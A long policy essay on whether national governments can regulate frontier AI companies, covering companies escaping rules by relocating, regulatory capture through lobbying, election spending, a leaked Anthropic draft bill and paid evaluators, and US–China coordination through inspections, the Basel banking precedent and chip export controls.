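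Other governments can copy only part of this. The United States can block foreign purchases of American companies and restrict exports of their technology, but it would struggle to bar Sam Altman from leaving the country because his company had moved. China's methods also work only on companies that started in China. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the start now, so an exit ban may keep existing companies in China but discourage founders from starting new ones there.

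China also used its power to keep a company's technology, not to slow its development. A government racing to lead in AI has good reason to stop its AI companies from leaving, whether or not it wants to regulate them. This weakens the argument that regulation will drive companies away, because the governments most worried about losing a company are also the most likely to block its exit.

### Rules on training and internal use

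Market-access rules work best when an inspector can examine what a company sells. A port inspector can see a cracked hull, and a regulator can test a chatbot that anyone can use. But a company may use a model only for its own research for months before selling it.

A rule on training is therefore easier to escape if it applies only to data centers in the country. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that if the EU regulated research and development itself, research would probably move out of the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a small example from copyright, in which a company could process copyrighted works outside the EU, rely on uncertainty about how far European copyright law reaches, and still produce a model that affects the EU market.

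A government can make escape harder by regulating the company instead of the data center. An American law could limit how fast any company headquartered in the United States trains its models, whether the chips are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. It could also cover anyone in the United States who uses an unreleased model for research. Most of the researchers would be in San Francisco even if the model ran in the Gulf, so to escape the law, the company would have to move them too.

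Governments can also make market access depend on how a company developed its product. The child labor laws of 1916 and 1938 did this with cloth, which looks the same whether or not children made it. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, even if the farm is in Iowa. A government could similarly ban the sale of models from any company that broke a speed limit on AI development, wherever it trained them.

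Such a ban deters a company only if the market is worth more than the head start. In Gan's scenario, with a prize of $100 billion, a three-month lead is worth about $5 billion. A company that earns $2 billion a year in a country would have to lose that market for two and a half years before the ban cost it as much. If it earned $20 billion a year there, three months would be enough. For an American company, the United States is probably the only market valuable enough for a short ban to cost that much.

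The government would also have to find out about the breach. A gigawatt data center is hard to hide because it needs such a large power supply, but an inspector outside can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The company's records would show which, but a foreign government may not let American inspectors in to see them. Employees could report a breach, though fewer of them would know about it if AI agents were running the experiments.

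A company could escape a well-drafted American rule only by moving its researchers, finding chips that the US government couldn't withhold, and giving up its American customers. No American frontier company is known to have tried this.

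## Can companies capture the regulator?

A company that can't escape a rule by moving can still try to change it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or some of its members, bends regulation toward its own interests. If AI companies can do this, they will have more reason to try as the government gains more power over them.

The economist George Stigler wrote the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto America's main routes since its creation in 1938.

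Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings each of five companies $20 million. No customer will give up an afternoon to fight over a dollar, but a company would gain by spending up to $20 million to keep the rule, so politicians hear mostly from the companies. A person who fears an AI catastrophe has far more than a dollar at stake, but her letter to Congress barely changes the odds, so she too has little reason to write it.

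Almost any rule suits some company, so capture is easier to allege than to show. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should say what policy would serve the public, be ready to defend that view, and show that actual policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it.

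California's AI laws might be a case of regulatory capture, but the evidence is not clear. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the state later enacted the milder SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds that across the states, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Policy moved in the direction the companies had pushed for. But Newsom gave reasons other than industry opposition for his veto, and people with no stake in any AI company disagreed about whether SB 1047 would serve the public.

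### Weak rules and closed doors

Companies that capture a regulator can weaken its rules, which Carpenter calls "corrosive" capture, or use it to keep newcomers out, as in Stigler's airline example. Weaker rules would intensify a race among AI companies, whereas keeping newcomers out would ease it.

Corrosive capture lets the race continue, and companies can achieve it without changing the law. In the two-company game, a fine of 2 stopped the race only if inspectors caught more than half of breaches. If lobbyists get the inspectors' budget cut and the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, both companies race again.

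Capture that keeps newcomers out may slow the race, because every additional company gives the others more reason to hurry. But the public pays higher prices, and a few companies end up with more power and more money to spend on weakening the next rule. Protection from newcomers also makes winning more valuable, which gives the remaining companies more reason to race each other. In Gan's scenario, a three-month lead was worth about $5 billion when the prize was $100 billion. If protection raised the prize to $150 billion, the same lead would be worth about $8 billion.

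### How companies influence AI policy

Most influence happens in private, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people who had watched it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They invited nobody from companies that develop general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

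| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Funding and working with academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status as experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda by influencing which problems and solutions politicians discuss. One example is the claim that the United States must not regulate AI because doing so would make it lose an arms race with China. A government that hears this often enough may lose the will to restrain its companies, so what seems to be unwillingness to regulate can be aKresult of company influence. Voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, are another example because they can become the starting point for legislation.

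Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars. Most interviewees also thought that American AI policy had not been captured at that point.

The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the laws on frontier companies took effect. The interviews are good evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but not of how often they succeed.

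In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments that companies, universities and others had sent to US federal agencies about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. However, companies can also make their case to officials in meetings, so comments may be the wrong place to look.

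### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

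These sums are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. Anthropic's $3.53 million is less than a thousandth of the $5 billion that a three-month lead could be worth, so the company could afford to spend far more if it thought that would help.

The companies and their investors gave much more to election campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the November elections. The money went to groups that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks with different aims did most of the spending.

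| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Some large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| In Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

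The donor figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*; and Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Sledge notes that Anthropic gave its money on condition that none of it went to elections. But a gift that covers a group's other expenses can free up money for campaigns.

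Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending on his race. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future then avoided most close races. The most it spent on a competitive November race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

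Campaign money can still influence politicians it is never spent against. The AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of its dominance. In 2026, Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Lawmakers who know this have less reason to fear Fairshake than those who know only that it won 92% of its races.

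The elections are weak evidence of capture. The companies tried hard to choose their regulators, but they worked against each other, and voters often rejected their candidates. The spending may have had more effect on Congress than on voters, but nobody can measure that yet.

### People who change sides

Companies and governments also exchange staff, a practice known as the revolving door. Michael Kratsios left Scale AI and became President Trump's science adviser. Sriram Krishnan went from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to a White House job on AI policy. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute under President Biden, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley Park summit as Britain's prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

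None of these moves proves that anyone did a favor for a past or future employer. But two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU AI Act.

Officials may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An AI regulator's staff would be more tempted, because frontier companies pay several times what a government does.

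But a ban on such moves would leave the government with few people who understand frontier models. Moritz von Knebel, in a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, writes that secondments, in which a company lends staff to a regulator, build expertise but raise the same worry about the revolving door. Britain compromised in Sunak's case by letting him take the jobs but barring him from lobbying its government for two years after he left office.

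### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on October 16, 2026, that Anthropic, which publicly supports regulation, had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, as a leak had revealed. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies" that Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

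*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that would require the largest companies to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and have outsiders evaluate their models every 180 days. The draft was unfinished, with an empty section for findings and blanks where some of the penalties should be.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Blocking it would take several steps:

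1. An evaluator that finds such a risk reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
2. The department builds its own detailed case and takes it to a federal court in Washington.
3. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public.
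4. If the department wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a suspension directly.

Courts often give some weight to an agency's technical judgment, but under the draft they could give none. Each side would have to persuade a judge who probably has no background in AI, and the company would know far more about its model than the government's lawyers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it directed the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it.

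The draft would also preempt the state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, though Anthropic itself expects AI to change very quickly. Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves.

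The reported provisions would do little about the race. A model that made research twice as fast might not pose an imminent risk of killing anyone, so the government could not block it on those grounds. A company could also gain a lead of several months between two evaluations.

The draft can also be read more sympathetically. Hashim considers its provisions on companies' security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. He also thinks it reflects Anthropic's experience of what he calls a capricious executive branch. The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused a contract term, so it had good reason to want a judge to check an angry official's power over it. Protection from arbitrary orders is in the public interest too. But as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained, Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would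 enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim reports that Cimino also suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Amodei's November principles did move closer to the critics' positions on who should test models and when the government could block training.

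The episode isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because no government adopted the draft. The draft shows what Anthropic asked for, and critics forced a revision, which suggests that Anthropic could not simply get what it wanted. But the critics could object only because somebody leaked the text.

OpenAI's published proposal has a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors needed for the system to work. If Congress followed such a proposal, the state laws could disappear before anything effective replaced them.

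### Why a paid evaluator may be lenient

Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay the evaluators who judged them, so long as the payment did not depend on the result. This safeguard covers only the current contract. An evaluator that fails a model still gets its fee, but the company can hire a different evaluator next time.

Suppose a failed evaluation costs a company $500 million in delays. A strict evaluator has a 20% chance of failing its model, and a lenient one has a 5% chance. The expected cost is $100 million with the strict evaluator and $25 million with the lenient one, so the company would pay up to $75 million more for the lenient one. The company can get a lenient evaluation without bribing anyone if it can choose its evaluator, and evaluators that want work will learn what it prefers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators under the draft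 would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Reputation gives evaluators a reason to be strict, since nobody will trust one that approved a disastrous model. But a disaster may come years later or never, while the AI company can cancel the evaluator's contract now. Credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, but the banks that issued mortgage securities paid them for ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

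Evaluators who work inside a company have a further reason to be lenient. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. METR's first findings about Anthropic were unflattering, which counts against the comparison, but METR still depends on the company for access.

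### The charge that regulation protects incumbents

Others worry that companies like Anthropic want too much regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting startups. A draft executive order that leaked soon afterward contained nearly the same accusation against the people behind state AI laws, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Horowitz and Andreessen presented themselves as defending startups against large companies that use the government to block competition.

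The writer Cory Doctorow came to a related conclusion from the left. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argued that governments could break up the big technology companies or make them spend their monopoly profits on policing themselves, but not both. Only very large companies can afford the policing, so a government that relies on it needs them to stay big.

Regulation can favor large companies because a fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 20% for one with $100 million. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this raising rivals' costs. It also uses the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both wanted liquor stores closed on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because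 it was good for business. Sincere campaigners can win a rule, and companies can then shape its details in their favor.

There is little evidence that AI companies have used regulation to shut out competitors. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill's exemptions for startups, which a company trying to keep startups out would be unlikely to do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that protect them from competition. The people making the accusation have interests too. Horowitz gave $25 million to a network that wants light regulation, which would benefit many of his firm's investments.

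The charge of capture is more plausible for other rules. A license to train models could easily favor companies that already had one, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board favored existing airlines. A ban on open-weight models would remove the cheapest competitors to closed models. If Anthropic or OpenAI asked for such a ban, legislators would have good reason to want independent evidence that open-weight models are dangerous.

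A speed limit would also suit whichever company was ahead, because if everyone has to slow down equally, rivals lose their chance to catch up. Karpf makes this sort of objection, though he believes Amodei's concern is genuine. He thinks each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which is winning the race, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He would rather have the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law aggressively than let the industry design its own regulator.

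Anthropic may support regulation to protect its lead. That is a good reason not to let the company write the law, but a weak reason to reject a limit on the speed of AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run competing AI companies, endorsed the September proposal by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and they can't all be protecting the same lead. A rule that stops the race protects the public whatever its supporters' motives.

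### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

Motives matter when legislators decide how far to trust a company's advice. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motives if the rule places no burden on it. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so a cynical company in its position might have endorsed the bill as readily as a sincere one.

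Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. If a sincere company would endorse a painless rule 95% of the time and a self-serving one 90% of the time, an endorsement raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 51%. If the figures for a rule that would hurt the company were 80% and 10%, an endorsement would raise the chance to 89%.

The best evidence that a company isn't trying to capture the regulator is support for regulation that goes against its own interests. A company could back a rule that hurts it more than its rivals, accept evaluators it can't choose or dismiss, or keep supporting a speed limit on AI development after it has fallen behind. Anthropic's record is mixed. It delayed training its next model, which was expensive, but the waiting period it adopted for itself is much shorter than the one Amodei proposed for everyone.

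Another test is whether a company asks for the same things in private as in public. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Legislators could make this easier to check by publishing every draft bill companies send them.

### Remedies and how well they have worked

The most encouraging evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the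 limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

A government could charge every frontier AI company a fee and assign the evaluators itself. But with so few companies, evaluators would soon be assigned to the same ones again, and they might still hope for a job with one of them.

Fees from a whole industry can also put pressure on a regulator. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration, which in return has to meet review deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. An AI regulator should therefore collect fees without promising the companies anything in exchange.

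Licensing gives a regulator the power to punish a lenient auditor. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2023, its inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the overall rate was probably lower, but two decades of supervision hadn't solved the problem. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and used them to learn which of its audits the board was going to inspect. It paid a $50 million fine for this in 2019.

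Wei and colleagues also recommend giving civil society groups more access to policymaking, particularly before anyone has drafted a bill. Many American states already pay a consumer advocate to argue against electric companies when they ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed the companies somewhat lower profits in states with such an advocate.

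In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed letting a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and sue if the regulator failed to act. For AI, this would mean letting outsiders read evaluators' unpublished reports, so the group would need strict secrecy rules. Companies might try to capture the group as well, perhaps by funding it or hiring its staff. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that other groups compete for the role, so that a group that became too friendly with the industry could lose it.

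## Can national rules bind competitors abroad without a world government?

The case for national regulation starts from the premise that states, unlike companies, have no authority above them that can end a race. But states have sometimes ended races by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and in 1987 countries with rival chemical industries agreed in Montreal to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If states could do the same for AI, a country could regulate its own companies without leaving foreign competitors free to race.

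### How states cooperate without a sovereign

In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane asked why rival governments sometimes keep agreements that nobody enforces. They argued that cooperation depends on how far the governments' interests overlap, how many governments are involved, and how much each cares about future dealings with the others.

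The prospect of future years can deter a government from cheating, because the other government can respond by cheating too. In the game between governments, each gets 3 points if both regulate and 1 if neither does, and a government that lets its companies race while the other regulates gets 4. Suppose they play every year, and the chance of another year is always *w*. Each regulates until the other stops, and then never regulates again. A government that keeps the agreement expects a total of 3 / (1 − *w*) points. One that cheats gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, for an expected total of 4 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if *w* is one third or more.

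Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. *w* has to be at least 58% if the other government takes two years to notice, and at least 76% if it takes four. Axelrod and Keohane therefore stress reliable information and quick feedback. They also point out that the victim must know who cheated and be able to punish that government alone, which is much easier with two governments than with fifty.

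AI looks promising on these counts, since only the United States and China have companies near the frontier and they will be dealing with each other for decades. But the threat of retaliation works only if the victim can still carry it out. If a year of secret racing gave one country lasting dominance, that country would collect 4 points every year instead of 1, and no value of *w* would be high enough to deter it from racing.

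### Would a government rather win, or have nobody race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) is a prisoner's dilemma. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. If those assumptions hold, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the data centers to stop the system from being finished. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it, if its makers lost control. The few people who controlled it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

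A government that accepts all this would rather have nobody build superintelligence than build it first. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the Stag Hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to its rival, but that would make holding back best whatever the rival did, so they seem to have swapped the two numbers. If the country that races alone gets the 2 instead, a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing. Holding back is then better if *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%, and even mediocre inspections might provide that much confidence.

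Another of their examples is less comforting. American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they fear that as much as losing control. So they build one, though they would prefer that neither country did. Inspections that lowered the 20% to 5% would change their decision.

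The trust dilemma disappears if a government thinks it can win safely. Gan models a pause between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, valuing a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If neither country pulls ahead, each gets half of the control. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A lone racer faces a 20% chance of catastrophe, so winning is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Mutual restraint carries a 10% chance and is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If the lone racer's risk were above 34%, winning would be worth less than mutual restraint, and the two countries would be in a trust dilemma instead. Whether governments can trust each other therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous their advisers think winning would be.

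The argument also fails if AI's military value builds up gradually, because then a country can gain from being slightly ahead without frightening its rival into an attack. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence because they expect that a project to build it would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies do their most advanced research on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Governments also don't talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

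### What inspectors would have to achieve

Without an international agreement, rules that slow AI development in one country can make the world less safe. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if the leading country and its follower both race. A monthly cap on risk in the leading country alone raises it to 97%, because the cap slows the leader when its models are most dangerous and lets the follower catch up. Fixed limits on how companies use compute spread the delay over the whole period and lower the chance to 41%. If both countries pause for two years and continue safety research, it falls to 7%.

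These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defense. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after the two-year pause. So a pause provides safety only if somebody uses the time to make both countries' AI safe.

To keep a pause going, inspectors have to deter secret research. In Gan's example, a country that complies gets 2.5. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if inspectors catch it in time, because its rival then starts racing again. If the chance of catching it is *q*, cheating doesn't pay when

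3.2(1 − *q*) + 1*q* ≤ 2.5,

or when *q* is at least 32%. This is a low bar, though a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time, and a nervous government might want better odds.

As chips accumulate, a cheater needs less time to catch up with the paused leader, so inspectors have to find the breach faster. They need about a 3% chance of finding it each month at the start of the pause, and nearly 7% after two years. In the example, inspections that good would lower each country's payoff by 0.9 at the start and 1.8 after two years. Before subtracting inspections, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 for complying minus 1 for racing). After 18.9 months, inspections would take away more than that gain, and each country would rather race.

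Gan chose the costs and payoffs for illustration, so the date means little. Halving inspection costs extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling them prevents the agreement from starting. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for any agreement at the original cost. A pause will therefore become harder to police as Chinese companies gain compute. This is a reason to negotiate early.

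Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centers are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the harder problem of checking whether scientists are doing forbidden research, perhaps through a technical body with staff from the signatory countries.

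Inspectors may see too much. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets that a rival could use in war. Inspections also can't keep a government in an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the missile treaty of 1991, perhaps the closest parallel to an AI agreement. START had detailed verification procedures, but Russia later suspended its part in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of breaking it.

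### How bank regulators made a common rule

Bank regulators faced much the same problem in the 1980s and solved a good part of it without a treaty. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders lose before anyone else does. More capital makes a bank safer, but a bank with less can usually lend more cheaply. *The ‘ebb and flow’ of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking* describes how officials want their banks to be stable at home but also to compete abroad.

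In August 1982, Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts. The largest American banks had lent Latin American borrowers more than the banks' entire capital. The next year, Congress passed a law that told regulators to set minimum capital requirements and to encourage other governments to do the same. American banks objected that stricter rules would make them lose business to Japanese banks, which held much less capital. A committee of regulators from rich countries had been meeting in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s, but its members could not agree on what counted as capital.

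In January 1987, American and British regulators stopped waiting for the Basel Committee to agree and announced a common standard for bank capital. Any large international bank needed to operate in New York and London, where regulators might refuse to let it expand if it didn't meet the standard. Japan agreed later that year, after winning permission for its banks to count 45% of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital. The rest of the committee followed, and it published the Basel accord in July 1988.

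The accord gave international banks until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million in capital for a $100 million loan to a company, $4 million for $100 million in home mortgages, and none for a loan to a rich country's government. No court could enforce the accord, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. Average capital at major banks in the committee's countries rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996.

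Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) credits American and British power, along with a shared understanding after the debt crisis that banks needed more capital. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, see no joint gain. They argue that American politicians wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that Japan agreed only after the United States used its market power to rule out the status quo. In an article for the Cato Institute, Oatley also argues that international finance didn't need international rules, because national regulators could divide the work among themselves.

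If the Basel accord was meant to hurt Japanese banks, it failed at first. John Wagster (1996) found that investors in Japanese banks gained from news about the accord, while investors in other countries' banks did not. A rule can make banks safer even if the people who wrote it also wanted to hurt a competitor. But Chinese officials would probably read an American proposal to slow AI the way Oatley and Nabors read Basel, especially if it preserved an American lead.

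The accord's later history shows that a rule can fail when regulators measure the wrong thing. The accord required as much capital for a loan to the safest company as for a loan to the riskiest, so banks moved safe loans off their books and kept risky ones. A revised accord in 2004 let large banks estimate risk with their own models. Lehman Brothers reported a core capital ratio of about 11% a few months before it went bankrupt in 2008. AI companies would respond similarly to a limit on training compute, by moving work into whatever the limit didn't count.

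The Basel agreement also came six years after Mexico's announcement, and banks then had four more years to comply. Regulators could already inspect their own banks' accounts, and Japan was an American ally. China is not, and its AI companies can do without American customers more easily than Japanese banks could do without New York, though they find it harder to do without American chips.

### Export controls on chips

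Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can apply to a company that sells nothing in the United States. In November 2026, the best chip China could buy with a license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

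Smugglers get around the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, more than the 100,000 chips xAI's Memphis data center opened with. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. That December, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that computers with Nvidia chips were probably being smuggled, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

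China can also make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to make their own, and that they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls will keep working for some time, but the longer they last, the more reason China has to catch up.

Export controls slow a foreign competitor but don't commit it to anything. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises that to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. Better security at American companies might therefore slow China more than restricting its supply of chips. Export controls also reduce the goodwill that an agreement would need. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the latest controls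 will test the fragile détente between the two countries. The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits that inspectors can check, which would make them more like the threat of exclusion from New York.

### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader version of that threat in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify each country whose government enforced them. Member countries would refuse imports that used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Each government would regulate companies in its own country, so the organization would not have to.

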